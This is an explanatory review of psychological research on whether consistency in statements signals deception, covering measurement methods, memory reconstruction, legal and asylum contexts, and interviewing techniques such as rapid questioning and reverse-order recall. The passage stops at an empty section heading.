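# Consistency as a Cue to Deception in Human Interviewing Research

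## The four kinds of consistency and how they are measured

Many people believe that consistent accounts are true and inconsistent ones are lies. Hudson, Vrij and colleagues (2020), in *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder*, call this belief the consistency heuristic and credit the idea to Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall, two psychologists in Gothenburg who wrote about it in 1999. Since then researchers have tested the belief in dozens of experiments in which some volunteers lie and others tell the truth. The results depend a good deal on which two things the researchers compare and how they score the comparison.

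### One alibi, four comparisons

Suppose someone steals a laptop from an office at one o'clock on a Tuesday, and the police suspect Nora, who works there. Nora says she was having lunch at an Italian restaurant with her friend Tom. Tom, interviewed separately, says the same.

Within-statement consistency is the agreement between the details a person gives in a single interview. It is lower if Nora first says that she ordered as soon as she sat down, and twenty minutes later that she waited for Tom before ordering. Between-statement consistency is the agreement between accounts that the same person gives on different occasions. It is lower if Nora says on Tuesday evening that Tom ate pizza and a week later that he ate pasta. Within-group consistency is the agreement between accounts that people give separately about an experience they claim to share. It is lower if Tom remembers sitting at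 the bar and Nora remembers a table by the window. Statement-evidence consistency is the agreement between a person's account and independent evidence, such as street camera footage of Nora outside the office at ten past one.

Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016) use these four categories in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, their review of research on suspects who act together. The division is useful because a liar has a different amount of control over each kind. Nora can keep her own story straight by herself, but to match Tom's account she must have agreed the story with him beforehand, and to match the camera footage she must know that there is a camera.

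A group can also rank differently on different kinds of consistency. In the thesis *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, Deeb (2017) interviewed 150 people twice about two events and changed the question format for some of them in the second interview. The liars repeated fewer details across the two interviews than the honest people did, but were more consistent within an interview. A claim that a suspect was consistent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what was compared.

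### The mock crime

In a real investigation, investigators may never learn for certain whether an interviewee lied. Researchers therefore decide in advance who will lie, often by using a mock crime. Some volunteers commit a staged theft, others do something innocent, and all then try to convince an interviewer of their innocence.

In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) ran a fairly typical version with 48 criminology students. The 24 guilty students each received a key, slipped into a seminar room and took a wallet from a table. The 24 innocent students spent a short time in an office, where they played Tetris, did arithmetic, looked up "dinosaur" on Wikipedia and answered questions about a documentary clip. The researchers had put things in the office to ask about later, including a Homer Simpson poster and a vase of yellow flowers.

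Every student then had to persuade an interviewer that they had done the office tasks and had not taken the wallet. To build an alibi, the guilty students could question the experimenter about those tasks for as long as they liked, but the experimenter answered only what they asked. Anyone the interviewer disbelieved had to write a page about their least favourite school course. A week later, without warning, a different interviewer asked the same questions again. Two coders independently marked each pair of recorded answers as the same or different.

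Other laboratories use different procedures. In the mock crime of *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, volunteers were randomly made guilty or innocent by picking one of two sealed envelopes. Masip and colleagues took their guilty students from morning classes and their innocent ones from evening classes, which kept the groups from sharing information but was not random assignment. The law school assigns classes by surname, so the groups probably did not differ in any way that matters. Rewards also vary. In *Police suspect interviews with autistic adults*, mock suspects had ten minutes to prepare and believed that convincing the interviewer would enter them in a draw for a £50 voucher.

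A study of statement-evidence consistency also needs evidence that does not by itself show who is guilty. Hartwig (2005), in the thesis *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, sent guilty students into a shop to steal money from a briefcase, and innocent students into the same shop on an errand that made them touch the briefcase. Witness reports and fingerprints therefore fitted both groups, so the groups had to be told apart by what they said about having been there. Hartwig scored whether suspects mentioned the incriminating facts when they talked freely, and whether they contradicted those facts when the interviewer asked directly.

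The obvious weakness of the whole design is that the liars lie because an experimenter told them to, and stand to lose very little.

### Counting details

Coders usually begin by dividing the transcripts into details. Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, count four in the statement that the thief sat at the rightmost table: the thief, the sitting, the position and the table. Hudson and colleagues count five in a sentence about a Christmas Day walk on a sandy, freezing beach. The coder then compares the later account with the earlier one and sorts the details into four types. A repetition appears in both accounts, an omission is dropped from the later account, and a commission is added to it. A contradiction is a detail in the later account that replaces an earlier one and conflicts with it.

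Terms differ from paper to paper. Memory researchers tend to call an added detail a reminiscence and a dropped one a forgotten detail. They may also use "commission" for a false addition, but here it means any addition, true or false.

Nora's case shows how much this leaves open to interpretation. On Tuesday she says, "I had lunch with Tom at the Italian place in Mill Street. We sat by the window. I had soup, he had pizza, and we paid cash." A week later she says of the same lunch, "I had lunch with Tom at the Italian place in Mill Street. It was raining and the waiter was slow. I had soup and he had pasta."

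A coder might find eight details in each version. Five are repetitions (lunch, Tom, the Italian place, Mill Street, the soup). The window and the cash are omissions, the rain and the slow waiter are commissions, and pizza in one version and pasta in the other is a contradiction. These ten items can be scored in several defensible ways.

| What the coder counts | Nora's score |
|---|---|
| Central details only (who, what, where) | 4 of 4, or 100% |
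| Repetitions set against contradictions, ignoring the rest | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| Share of the first account that returns in the second | 5 of 8, or 63% |
| Repetitions among all ten items | 5 of 10, or 50% |
| The same, but with the opening sentence as a single detail | 2 of 7, or 29% |

All of these scores are valid. A researcher interested in outright contradictions will prefer 83%, and one interested in overlap will prefer 50%. The choice can change what a study finds. Dianiska and Meissner (2023), in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, describe an experiment in which truth tellers were more consistent than liars, and add that the comparison included only contradictory and consistent items. Sakrisvold (2022), in the thesis *Come lie with me*, treats low overlap and outright contradiction as separate measures and concludes that whether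 honest and lying pairs differ depends on the measure and on how salient the details are. The preprint *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which pools 52 studies, calls for more transparent coding and for separating central inconsistencies from peripheral ones.

When a student answered "I don't know" in both interviews, Masip and colleagues' coders marked the pair as consistent, because the two answers were the same. With that rule, a statistical model that guessed guilt from the consistency score classified 69% of the students correctly. Accuracy was 67% when the researchers left such pairs out and 94% when they scored repeated evasions as inconsistent. It is doubtful that consistency explains the increase, because evasive answers alone classified 88% of the students correctly, so the new score largely measured evasion.

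The percentages for the four kinds of consistency may not share a denominator. Krix and colleagues showed 84 police students a short film of a theft and had them describe it honestly twice, a week apart. In the second accounts, about 69% of the details were repetitions, 27% were new and 3% were contradictions. The students also left out about 24% of their original details, but this figure can't simply be added to the other three because it is a share of the first account. The figures also show that an overall inconsistency score for sincere people consists almost entirely of additions and omissions rather than contradictions.

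Trained coders at least agree with one another. In the study by Hudson and colleagues, a second coder coded a quarter of the interviews, and agreement ranged from .88 for contradictions to .98 for repetitions on an index where 1 is perfect. This shows that two people can apply the same rule in the same way, but not that the rule captures what a detective or a juror would mean by "consistent".

### Ratings of whole statements

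The other method is to have judges read or watch the whole accounts and rate them on a scale from inconsistent to consistent. A rating can reflect how much each contradiction matters, which a simple count of details can't. If Nora had changed the restaurant and kept the soup, most people would think that worse than changing the soup and keeping the restaurant, though each is one contradiction. However, nobody knows what rule a judge is following.

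Hudson and colleagues describe an experiment by Granhag and Strömwall in which 125 people watched the same three interviews with one suspect. Of the 78 who gave consistency as a reason for their verdict, 38 thought the three statements consistent and 40 thought them inconsistent. In Hudson and colleagues' own study, 285 laypeople rated pairs of transcripts for overall consistency and for each of the four categories of detail. The researchers concluded that laypeople and expert coders mean different things by consistency.

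### Hedges' g and diagnostic value

Once every participant has a score, the researcher wants to know how far apart the liars and the truth tellers are. Laboratories use different scales, so a gap of one point means nothing by itself. Hedges' g solves this by expressing the gap in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals scatter around their group's average:

g = (truth tellers' mean − liars' mean) ÷ pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9))

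The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of the two groups, and N is the total number of people. The last factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. With this order of subtraction, g is positive when liars are less consistent and negative when they are more consistent.

If 20 truth tellers average 7 on a ten-point consistency scale, 20 liars average 6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2, the gap is half a standard deviation. Multiplying by the small-sample correction of about 0.98 gives a g of 0.49. Psychologists by convention call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but even with a medium effect the two groups' scores overlap a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth teller would outscore a randomly chosen liar only about 64% of the time. The spread matters as much as the gap, so with a standard deviation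 of 1, the same one-point difference would give a g of 0.98.

Diagnostic value is a better measure for counts. It is how many times as often a sign appears in one group as in the other, so a value of 1 means the sign doesn't help tell the groups apart. The counts below are invented, with 1,000 coded details from each group.

| Detail | Truth tellers | Liars | Diagnostic value for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
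| Repetition | 640 | 700 | 1.09 |
| Omission | 160 | 150 | 0.94 |
| Commission | 180 | 120 | 0.67 |
| Contradiction | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |

Contradictions are one and a half times as common among the liars as among the truth tellers (30 ÷ 20). Of the 50 contradictions in the table, 30 come from liars, so someone who took each one as a sign of lying would be right 60% of the time. But contradictions make up only 3% of the liars' details. If a researcher counts omissions, commissions and contradictions in the same transcripts together as "inconsistencies", the truth tellers have 360 and the liars 300. The diagnostic value then falls from 1.5 to 0.83, which makes inconsistency a weak sign of honesty.

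Such counts also don't show how many people the details came from. A thousand details may come from twenty speakers, and one confused speaker can produce most of the contradictions.

### Lying and being wrong

All these measures assess agreement, which is different from truth, and truth is different from sincerity. Hartwig adopts the psychologist Aldert Vrij's definition of deception as a deliberate attempt, successful or not and made without warning, to give someone else a belief that the speaker considers untrue. By that definition, a witness who misremembers is not lying, even if the testimony is false.

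Sincere people are wrong fairly often. In the experiment by Masip and colleagues, innocent students correctly answered 84% of the questions about things they had done and seen themselves half an hour or a week earlier. Repeated details can also be wrong. In the study by Krix and colleagues, about 8% of the details that film witnesses gave both times were false. Dianiska and Meissner point out that innocent people can become less consistent by becoming more accurate. If Nora sincerely believed that they paid cash, then finds the card slip in her coat and corrects herself, she contradicts her earlier statement.

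Liars also say many things that are true. The guilty students answered a third of the questions about the office correctly because they had asked the experimenter. Hartwig sorts lies into falsifications, which the speaker makes up entirely, distortions, which alter something true, and concealments, in which the speaker leaves something out or feigns ignorance. Distortions can be very hard to catch by comparing accounts. Nora may really have eaten soup by the window in Mill Street while Tom ate pizza, but on the Monday instead of the day they claim. Each can then describe the lunch from memory as often as anyone asks, even in separate rooms. Everything they say except the day is true, so it would take something like a dated receipt to expose the lie.

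## Why people distrust changing stories, and why honest accounts change

Most people expect a liar's story to change, so they would be reassured if Nora and Tom told the same story every time the police asked.

### How common the belief is

Strömwall and Granhag asked experienced police officers, prosecutors and judges about signs of lying. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* (Fisher, Vrij and Leins, 2013) reports that 82% of the officers, 72% of the prosecutors and 74% of the judges expected truth tellers' stories to be more consistent than liars'. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people about 17 features of what people say, such as clarity and amount of detail. Among them, 76% thought liars show more inconsistencies, 15% saw no difference and 6% thought liars show fewer. None of the other beliefs was as strong.

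The belief may still be right. Bogaard and colleagues class inconsistency as a valid sign of lying, based on earlier research. They count a sign as valid if more than 65% of studies found a difference in the expected direction, or if the effect was large enough. But knowing which signs are valid helped participants little. Each participant judged eight statements about a bad experience, half of them invented. People with more correct beliefs gave slightly higher credibility ratings to the true statements (a correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but they did not give lower ratings to the invented ones (0.01). Each statement was a single telling of about a minute and a half, so participants could have looked for inconsistency only within a statement.

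Police officers make finer distinctions among kinds of consistency and inconsistency. For *Police Officers’ Perceptions of Statement Inconsistency*, Deeb, Vrij and colleagues surveyed 71 officers in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom who had interviewed suspects for 17 years on average. Asked an open question about verbal signs of lying, 62% named the amount of detail and 46% named inconsistency. In their ratings, the officers associated contradictions and omissions with lying, and repetitions and commissions with honesty. They looked for contradictions more than anything else. Of the four kinds of consistency, they relied most on statement-evidence consistency and found it the easiest to judge.

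Officers with more years of interviewing were less inclined to take repetition as a sign of honesty (a correlation of −0.31). Deeb and colleagues think experience teaches officers that liars rehearse. That is plausible, but a correlation among 71 volunteers is weak evidence for it.

### Inconsistency in court

Trial lawyers use this distrust to discredit witnesses. *That's not what you said the first time* (Stanley and Benjamin, 2016) describes a technique called impeachment by omission, in which a lawyer attacks a witness for saying something at trial that was missing from an earlier statement. Fisher and colleagues quote a 1991 advocacy manual that advises lawyers to use an inconsistency if they find a true one "or if you can manufacture one". A standard instruction in American federal courts directs jurors to consider whether a witness has said something different before.

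Two studies in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *Inconsistencies in Children's Accounts* (2025), a bibliography with abstracts, concern child sexual abuse cases. Pichler and colleagues read transcripts of the police interviews and cross-examinations of 73 complainants and found that inconsistencies came up in cross-examination for 94.5% of them. Martschuk and colleagues read 56 Australian prosecution files. They found that 82% of cases ended in withdrawal or acquittal when prosecutors had recorded concerns about the complainant's inconsistency, and 78% ended in conviction when prosecutors regarded the complainant as largely consistent. We can't tell from the files whether inconsistency caused the withdrawals and acquittals, since a prosecutor may notice more inconsistencies in a case that already looks weak.

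### Does inconsistency make people disbelieve a speaker?

Asking people which signs of lying they rely on is a poor way to learn which ones they actually use. Before reading any transcripts, the 285 laypeople in the study by Hudson and colleagues rated how useful they thought various signs of lying were. These ratings had almost no relationship with the signs that correlated with their later verdicts.

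In one study, participants each read four pairs of interviews, with the interviews in each pair given a week apart, and judged whether each speaker was lying. They tended to believe speakers they rated as consistent, but their verdicts were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Their ratings of overall consistency correlated most strongly with the number of contradictions they thought they saw (−0.73), less with omissions (−0.46) and very little with commissions (−0.20). These correlations don't show the direction of influence, because a reader who has already decided that someone is lying may look for contradictions.

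Researchers can test whether inconsistency itself causes distrust by writing the inconsistencies into an account. Stanley and Benjamin mention a mock trial experiment in which jurors who heard inconsistent testimony thought the witness less effective and were less likely to convict. Sakrisvold's thesis, *Come lie with me*, tested this more precisely with short written cases in which two people gave statements. In some cases the statements contradicted each other, and in others they had few details in common. Readers found contradictory statements less believable than consistent ones and thought the suspects more likely to be guilty. They judged statements with little overlap no more harshly than consistent ones.

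People therefore seem to apply the consistency heuristic more narrowly than they describe it. Readers penalize contradictions but may not notice missing details. This could be different in a courtroom, where a lawyer points out the missing details.

### The argument behind the belief

People rarely spell out why a liar's story should change. The reasoning seems to be roughly this:

1. A liar has no memory of the event to draw on and must invent the details, so the details drift from one telling to the next.
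2. An honest person has a fixed memory of the event, so the details hold.
3. Therefore a person whose details change is probably lying.

Treating a changing story as a sign of lying assumes both that liars' stories change and that honest people's stories don't. Even if every liar's story changed, this wouldn't help identify liars if every honest story changed too. Both assumptions are wrong, since a liar can rehearse a story and repeat it, and honest people's memories change.

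Gilbert and Fisher (2006), in *The effects of varied retrieval cues on reminiscence in eyewitness memory*, showed people a short film of a mock crime and interviewed them twice. In the second interview, the average witness repeated about 20 details from the first, added 8 and dropped 9. None of the witnesses had any reason to lie, and 98% of them added at least two details. Even if every liar did the same, the diagnostic value of adding two details would be 100 ÷ 98, or 1.02, so a detective would learn almost nothing from it.

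### Why honest accounts change

Psychologists describe memory as reconstructive. People piece together an account of an event from the fragments that come to mind and fill the gaps with general knowledge, rather than replaying a recording. Nora may say she had soup at the Italian place on Tuesday because she nearly always has it there.

Fisher and colleagues argue that when an honest account changes, something else must have changed between the two interviews. The stored memory may have changed. Tom might mention the slow waiter over the weekend, and Nora might later be unable to say whether she noticed the waiter herself. Her willingness to answer may have changed, as when she reports only what she is sure of at the police station and then guesses under pressure in court. Or her search through memory may have changed, since it depends on cues (anything that prompts a recollection).

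Stanley and Benjamin think that changing cues explain much of the inconsistency in honest accounts. A detail comes to mind when the cues present at recall overlap with those present at the event. A new room, a different mood or another question brings new cues, so some details appear and others drop out. This can happen without anyone influencing the witness. Changing cues also explain why people later remember details they could not recall earlier.

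Interviewers can cause such changes. In *The effects of varied retrieval cues on reminiscence in eyewitness memory*, the thesis that preceded the 2006 article, Gilbert (2004) found that people recalled more new details when the second test used different cues from the first.

The effect can be large. Krix and colleagues asked 84 police students to describe a filmed theft. Some first wrote down whatever they remembered, while others filled in a booklet that prompted them with questions and asked for a sketch. A week later, all of them filled in the booklet. Commissions, or new details, made up 36% of the second account for students who had begun with free writing, compared with 19% for those who used the booklet twice. Both groups saw the same film and waited equally long, so the difference came from how they gave their first account.

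Delay also affects memory, mostly for peripheral details. Fisher and colleagues describe a study by Wagenaar and Groeneweg, who compared accounts that Holocaust survivors gave of their imprisonment in the 1940s with those they gave in the 1980s. Most recollections, especially of central events, stayed the same over forty years, but dates and the locations of objects sometimes changed. Judgements can change sooner. The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS) reports a study in which 59 Gulf War veterans completed a checklist of 19 war experiences one month and again two years after their return. Fifty-two changed at least one answer, and the item they changed most often was whether they had been in extreme danger. As many moved from yes to no as from no to yes, so forgetting alone can't explain the changes.

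### How accurate the changed details are

A lawyer who attacks a changed detail usually implies that it is false. In the laboratory, researchers can check the detail against the film. The table gives the percentage of details that were correct in two experiments. It also includes estimates of how well the students had done, which Krix and colleagues collected from 81 Dutch police detectives.

| Type of detail | Gilbert and Fisher | Krix and colleagues | Detectives' guess |
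|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 95% | 92% | 55% |
| Omission | 93% | 86% | 38% |
| Commission | 87% | 86% | 29% |
| Contradiction | 49% | 40% | 25% |

Details that witnesses drop or add between interviews are nearly as accurate as details they repeat. Gilbert and Fisher's average witness added about eight details in the second interview, and discarding them would remove about seven true details and one false one.

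Stanley and Benjamin found a wider gap when they showed 77 students 60 simple pictures and asked them to list the objects several times. The students were right about 91% of the objects they named both times, 73% of those they named only the first time and 72% of those they named only later. Inconsistent items were less reliable, but new ones were about as accurate as dropped ones. New details are at a disadvantage in this comparison because witnesses first mention them later, when memory has had longer to fade. They corrected for this by timing one group's first test to match the other group's second, and still found no difference between new and dropped items.

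The detectives thought new details would be about as unreliable as contradictions. Nearly half attributed their distrust to outside influence, such as news reports or conversations with other witnesses. That worry is reasonable in a real case. Krix and colleagues had told their students not to discuss the film, so the 86% applies to witnesses without outside influence. But the detectives also underestimated the accuracy of repeated details by 37 percentage points, which suggests they were pessimistic about memory in general.

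Contradictory answers are unreliable partly as a matter of logic. If Nora says once that Tom had pizza and once that he had pasta, and he had only one dish, at least one answer is wrong, so the two answers together can't be more than 50% accurate. Gilbert and Fisher's 49% is an average over both interviews, so it is almost the maximum possible, and one of the two answers must have been right in nearly all of the contradictory pairs. The 50% limit does not apply to the later answer alone. A witness who changes an answer only after checking a receipt could be right every time. The students in the other experiment had nothing to check, and their later answers were right 40% of the time.

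### One contradiction and the rest of the account

A lawyer who exposes a contradiction in a witness's description of a gun usually wants the jury to doubt the witness's description of the robber as well. Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999), in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, tested this inference by dividing witnesses' accounts of a simulated bank robbery into five parts: what the offender looked like, what he did, what the bystanders looked like, what they did, and the objects. How accurate or consistent a witness was on one part did not predict how accurate they were on the others.

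Fisher and colleagues suggest this happens because people process the parts of a complex event almost independently. Nora may have studied the menu closely and never looked at the waiter, so a mistake about the waiter is no reason to doubt what she says about the menu. In their experiments, the correlation between how often witnesses contradicted themselves and how inaccurate they were overall was generally between 0 and 0.35. They conclude that a contradiction is little or no guide to the accuracy of the rest of the testimony.

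The claim that contradictions have little relation to overall accuracy is easier to defend than the claim that they have none. Brewer and colleagues found that the number of contradictions helped somewhat to predict overall accuracy. Krix and colleagues excluded the contradictions and found that students who contradicted themselves more still tended to be less accurate in the rest of their statements, with a correlation of −0.32. If the scores follow a bell curve, the student with more contradictions in any pair would be the less accurate one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

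Stanley and Benjamin found a similar pattern when they counted dropped and added items in two experiments. Students who changed their lists more tended to be less accurate on the items they repeated. The correlation was −0.55, or −0.25 once the researchers removed the most extreme cases. They attribute this to differences in how sure people need to be before they speak. Someone who readily reports faint memories will make more mistakes and also change more answers, because faint memories come and go.

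A witness with an unusual number of contradictions deserves some extra caution. A single contradiction is much weaker evidence, because contradictions are normal in honest accounts. In a study by Krix and colleagues, police students honestly described a film that lasted just over two minutes, yet they contradicted themselves about four times each on average.

### Refugees interviewed twice

Most laboratory witnesses watch something unimportant and describe it a week or two later. An asylum seeker may have to describe torture or the death of a relative several times, months apart, and the decision may depend on whether the accounts match. Herlihy, Jobson and Turner (2012), in *Just Tell Us What Happened to You*, note that an asylum claim usually rests on the applicant's own account of persecution. There are often few documents to check it against.

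Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002), in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice, between 3 and 32 weeks apart. In both interviews, each refugee answered the same 15 questions about each of two events, one traumatic and one ordinary. All of them already had permission to stay in the United Kingdom through a group programme and had not needed to tell their story to get it, so they had no obvious reason to invent one.

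Every refugee's account changed between interviews. The refugees averaged about one discrepancy for every three pieces of information in the first account, counting new information as well as changed answers. Details they considered peripheral changed more than those they considered central. One man said in the first interview that the military police had slapped his group around and in the second that the police had beaten them badly. Herlihy and colleagues suggest that he may have been in a different mood, though an official might call the second version an exaggeration.

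Longer delays between interviews went with more discrepancies among refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress (a correlation of 0.70), but not among those with milder symptoms (−0.12). The researchers had not predicted this, and each group had only about 20 people, so other researchers would need to replicate the result. If it holds, applicants with severe symptoms will tend to seem less truthful the longer the government takes to interview them again.

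The study had no group of people with invented stories, so it can't show whether fabricators would have contradicted themselves more. But all 39 people in it had discrepancies in their accounts, so discrepancies alone are not evidence of fabrication.

British guidance at the time told officials that discrepancies and new claims of mistreatment might damage an applicant's credibility. The Home Office still often cites inconsistencies, or a failure to mention something at the earliest opportunity, as grounds for refusal, according to *The Texture of Narrative Dilemmas*, a study of professionals who work with asylum seekers. The Helen Bamber Foundation (2023), a British charity that supports survivors of trafficking and torture, has collected such professionals' explanations for these inconsistencies and omissions. Some applicants leave things out of a first interview because they are ashamed,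 fear traffickers, or suspect British officials of working with the government they fled. Others mention something in one interview but not another because only one interviewer asked about it directly.

### An innocent suspect corrects a mistake

Suppose now that Nora is innocent. On Tuesday evening she tells a detective that she met Tom at half past twelve and stayed until two, which covers one o'clock, when the laptop disappeared. On Thursday she finds a message she sent Tom at 12:55, saying that she was still at her desk. She realises that she can't have reached the restaurant before ten past one, and she rings the detective to say so.

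This is harder than a mix-up over pizza and pasta because the correction matters to the case. Nora no longer has an alibi for the time of the theft, and the detective is right to take that seriously. Whether she lied on Tuesday is a separate question. Her first answer was certainly wrong, but honest people often get times wrong, and an honest witness may contradict herself several times in one account.

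Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the call the detective thought there was a 10% chance that Nora was guilty, and that 10% of innocent suspects and 15% of guilty ones would call to change a time. The diagnostic value of the change itself is then 1.5, which raises the chance that Nora is guilty from 10% to 14%. The detective should raise it further for the lost alibi, but the call falls far short of showing that Nora lied.

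The call could even count in her favour. If Nora were guilty, she would have had good reason to leave her false alibi alone, unless she expected the police to look at Tom's phone. The detective can ask what made her check her messages, confirm the time of the message and ask Tom separately when she arrived. The call doesn't make her description of the restaurant less reliable.

If Nora says nothing, her story stays consistent but false. A detective who relies on consistency will believe it, and if the message comes to light later, she will look as though she had been hiding it. Innocent people who notice a mistake in their account therefore have a reason to keep quiet about it. Dianiska and Meissner also point out that detectives who distrust such a correction may be busy with Nora instead of looking for the person who took the laptop.

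## Rehearsed stories and contradictions within one interview

Suppose instead that Nora did take the laptop. She expects the police to question her, so she has time to decide what to tell them. That preparation can make it harder for a detective to catch her contradicting herself in the interview.

### How liars prepare

In *Guilty and innocent suspects' strategies during police interrogations* (2007), Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall had 82 police trainees question 82 mock suspects and studied how the suspects had approached the interview. Guilty suspects were more likely than innocent ones to have planned a strategy beforehand, and one of their most common strategies was to stick to their story.

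In *Do Suspects Use the Counter-Interrogation Strategies They Say They Use?*, researchers compared what 299 guilty mock suspects said about their strategies with the transcripts of their interviews. They identified fifteen strategies, including having a cover story and staying close to the truth. The suspects' reports matched their behaviour for only some strategies, such as having a cover story. So when liars say they stuck to their story, they are partly describing what they intended to do.

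Innocent people often don't prepare for a police interview. The psychologist Saul Kassin has suggested that this is because people tend to think the innocent don't get convicted, and because they overestimate how easily others can see that they are sincere. If Nora were innocent, she would probably rely only on her memory of the lunch.

Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013), in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, describe lying without rehearsal as a sequence of steps. A question brings the truth to mind, usually automatically. The speaker decides not to tell it, holds it back, and constructs a plausible answer that fits everything else they have said. After rehearsal, the speaker only has to remember to lie and recall the prepared answer, perhaps adjusting it a little. This takes less effort and removes the construction step, where a hurried liar is most likely to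 contradict an earlier answer.

### Rapid questions

Jeffrey Walczyk and his colleagues at Louisiana Tech University designed a questioning method that gives liars as little time as possible for that construction step. The examiner announces a topic but not the questions. Each question needs only a word or two in reply, and the examinee must answer as fast as possible. Some questions are logically related, so a careless lie in one answer will conflict with another answer.

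In two experiments that Walczyk's team published in 2009, 96 and 99 psychology students lied or told the truth about matters such as their studies and past jobs. In a 2012 study, participants answered questions about events they had watched on video. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a consistent answer were for truth tellers than for liars.

| Experiment | Compared with unrehearsed liars | Compared with rehearsed liars |
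|---|---|---|
| Own lives, first experiment (2009) | nearly 7 | not tested |
| Own lives, second experiment (2009) | 10 | 8 |
| Events on video (2012) | nearly 8 | 6.5 |

These are odds ratios, which can make a difference sound larger than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that truth tellers answer consistently 98% of the time, which is odds of 49 to 1. Unrehearsed liars with a tenth of those odds (4.9 to 1) would still answer consistently 83% of the time, and rehearsed liars with an eighth of them 86% of the time. For unrehearsed liars, a consistent answer would then have a diagnostic value for honesty of only 98 ÷ 83, or 1.2, while an inconsistent answer would have a diagnostic value for lying of 17 ÷ 2, or 8.5. So a contradiction in this kind of test is fairly strong evidence of a lie, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of honesty.

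Walczyk, Griffith and colleagues (2013), in *Eye Movements and Other Cognitive Cues to Rehearsed and Unrehearsed Deception*, then tried the method on a mock crime. Each of 138 students played a job applicant, and when the interviewer left her office, the student searched her desk and stole the money in it. A recorded voice later asked 36 short questions. One group answered truthfully and so admitted the theft. A second group lied about it without preparation, and a third lied after spending three minutes with a list of the nine questions they would have to lie about.

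Contradictions were rare, though they could be blatant. One student said the money was in envelope B and a few questions later denied having opened any envelopes. The truth tellers made no contradictions, the unrehearsed liars averaged 0.34 each and the rehearsed liars 0.59, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The 41 unrehearsed liars in this analysis made about 14 contradictions in total, so at least 27 of them made none. The analysis included only 37 truth tellers, and a group that small could easily produce no contradictions even if several honest people in a hundred would contradict themselves.

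The rehearsed liars contradicted themselves more than the unrehearsed ones, the opposite of the 2009 result. The difference is only about eight contradictions, so it may be due to chance. Walczyk and colleagues suggest that the students had prepared answers to the nine listed questions without working out how those answers fitted with the rest of the interview.

Preparation did hide another sign of lying, slower responses. On questions that needed more than a yes or no, unrehearsed liars took about a quarter of a second longer to respond than they did on harmless general questions, while rehearsed liars took about a twentieth of a second longer. By combining response times, wordiness and contradictions, the researchers correctly classified 84% of the truth tellers and unrehearsed liars. The best single cue was wordiness, with liars using more words.

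### Why the format matters

Several features of these sessions make contradictions more useful than they would be in a police interview.

The researchers wrote the related questions in advance, so they knew which answers had to agree. A detective questioning Nora about her lunch may never ask about the same fact twice. The students also had to answer at once, whereas Nora can pause, ask the detective to repeat the question, or say that she doesn't remember. Walczyk and colleagues note that the student with envelope B could have avoided the contradiction by answering "I don't know".

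The format also makes it easier for honest people to be consistent. They answered in a word or two about their own jobs or a theft they had just committed, so they had little to forget and little room to vary their wording. An innocent suspect may have to give a long account of an unremarkable afternoon several weeks earlier, and honest people make mistakes under those conditions. With the invented figures above, if honest people were inconsistent 10% of the time instead of 2%, and liars still 17%, the diagnostic value of a contradiction would fall from 8.5 to 1.7.

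### Face-to-face interviews

When a person conducts the interview, liars and truth tellers usually look more alike. In a 2012 experiment, Granhag and colleagues sent participants into a bookshop, where some stole a book and others only checked its price. All then denied the theft. When the interviewer presented the evidence at the start, the thieves' accounts were about as consistent within the interview as those of the innocent participants. In a similar experiment with groups of three, both guilty and innocent suspects scored at the top of the consistency scale when the interviewer presented the evidence early. Differences emerged when the interviewer held evidence back. Another team also found differences when it compared suspects' answers with a sketch they had drawn.

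Raters in these experiments scored whole accounts, while Walczyk's team counted conflicts between pairs of answers, so the different measures may explain part of the contrast. A rater who gives everyone top marks could be missing small contradictions, though a detective listening to the interview would probably miss them too.

An interviewer can still ask for the same information in more than one way. In a 2012 experiment by Vrij and colleagues, participants went on a mission and met two interviewers on the way. They told the truth to the one from a friendly organisation and lied to the one from a hostile organisation. Half of the participants met the friendly interviewer first. Each interviewer asked four questions about the participant's route, two asking for it in chronological order and two in reverse.

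Participants were at least four times as likely to contradict themselves when they lied as when they told the truth. Each participant did both, so the difference can't be due to the liars being more forgetful or careless people.

Asking for a story in reverse order is a simple way to test a memorised sequence. If Nora has invented a walk to the restaurant past the bank, the chemist and the post office, she can recite it forwards without thinking about where the places are. To recite it backwards, she has to work out the order again while trying to look relaxed, and she may put the chemist in the wrong place. If she really walked that way, she can picture the street and imagine walking back.

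The reverse-order technique comes from *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (2007), in which 80 mock suspects told the truth or lied about a staged event. Interviews in reverse order contained many more signs of lying than ordinary ones, and 55 police officers who watched some of the recordings judged the reverse-order ones more accurately. That study did not measure consistency. The route experiment did, but the researchers only analysed contradictions between the forward and backward accounts, and no group gave its route in the same order every time, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from reversing the order and how much from asking for the route four times.

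Both interviewers also asked about a route, which has a fixed order that an honest person can reconstruct from the map. Many things that detectives ask about, such as a conversation over lunch, have no such structure, so honest people might contradict themselves more often when they try to recount them in reverse order.

### The 2003 review of cues

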